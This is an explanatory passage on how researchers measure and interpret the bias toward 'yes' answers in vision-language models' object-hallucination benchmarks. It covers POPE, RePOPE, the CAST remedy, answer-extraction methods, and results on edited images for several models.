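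Comparing the versions helps to separate a general bias toward "yes" from a bias about particular objects. In *CAST*, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, wrongly answered "yes" to 197 of 1,500 questions about absent objects in the random version and 274 of 1,500 in the popular version. A general bias should affect both about equally, so the extra 77 errors suggest that the model is biased toward treating common objects as present.

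However, some of these errors may be correct answers, because COCO's labels sometimes miss objects, and common objects are probably the easiest to overlook in the background. *Mask What Matters* (2026) therefore uses RePOPE, a 2025 revision that corrects wrong labels and removes ambiguous cases.

*CAST*'s remedy, which changes how the model attends to the image, reduced false "yes" answers in the popular version from 274 to 120. But it also increased the number of objects the model missed from 140 to 223, so accuracy rose only from 86.2% to 88.6%.

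*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) measures bias toward "yes" as the percentage of "yes" answers minus 50. By that measure, *CAST*'s remedy moved LLaVA-1.5-7B from +4.5 to −3.4. The bias shrank somewhat, but the model went from saying "yes" slightly too often to saying "no" slightly too often.

How researchers extract an answer can also affect the result. They may search the model's written reply for "yes" or "no", or compare the probabilities it assigns to particular tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* warns that the choice of tokens can distort scores, and it could not verify which method produced any of the published results it surveyed.

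Evidence on the "yes" tendency in newer commercial models is less direct. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 correctly answered 97.1% of questions about whether an object was present in original pictures and 57.7% for edited ones. In 36.5% of the edited cases, it gave the answer that fitted the original. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 62.3% correctly on the edited pictures, and the open Qwen3-VL-32B answered 74.4% correctly.

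Vo and colleagues asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The first five models were right about all the original pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones. The correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered pictures, so a preference for "yes" would produce the same pattern as an expectation of four legs. Asking about five legs as well would distinguish these two explanations. POPE avoids the problem with an even split of "yes" and "no" answers.
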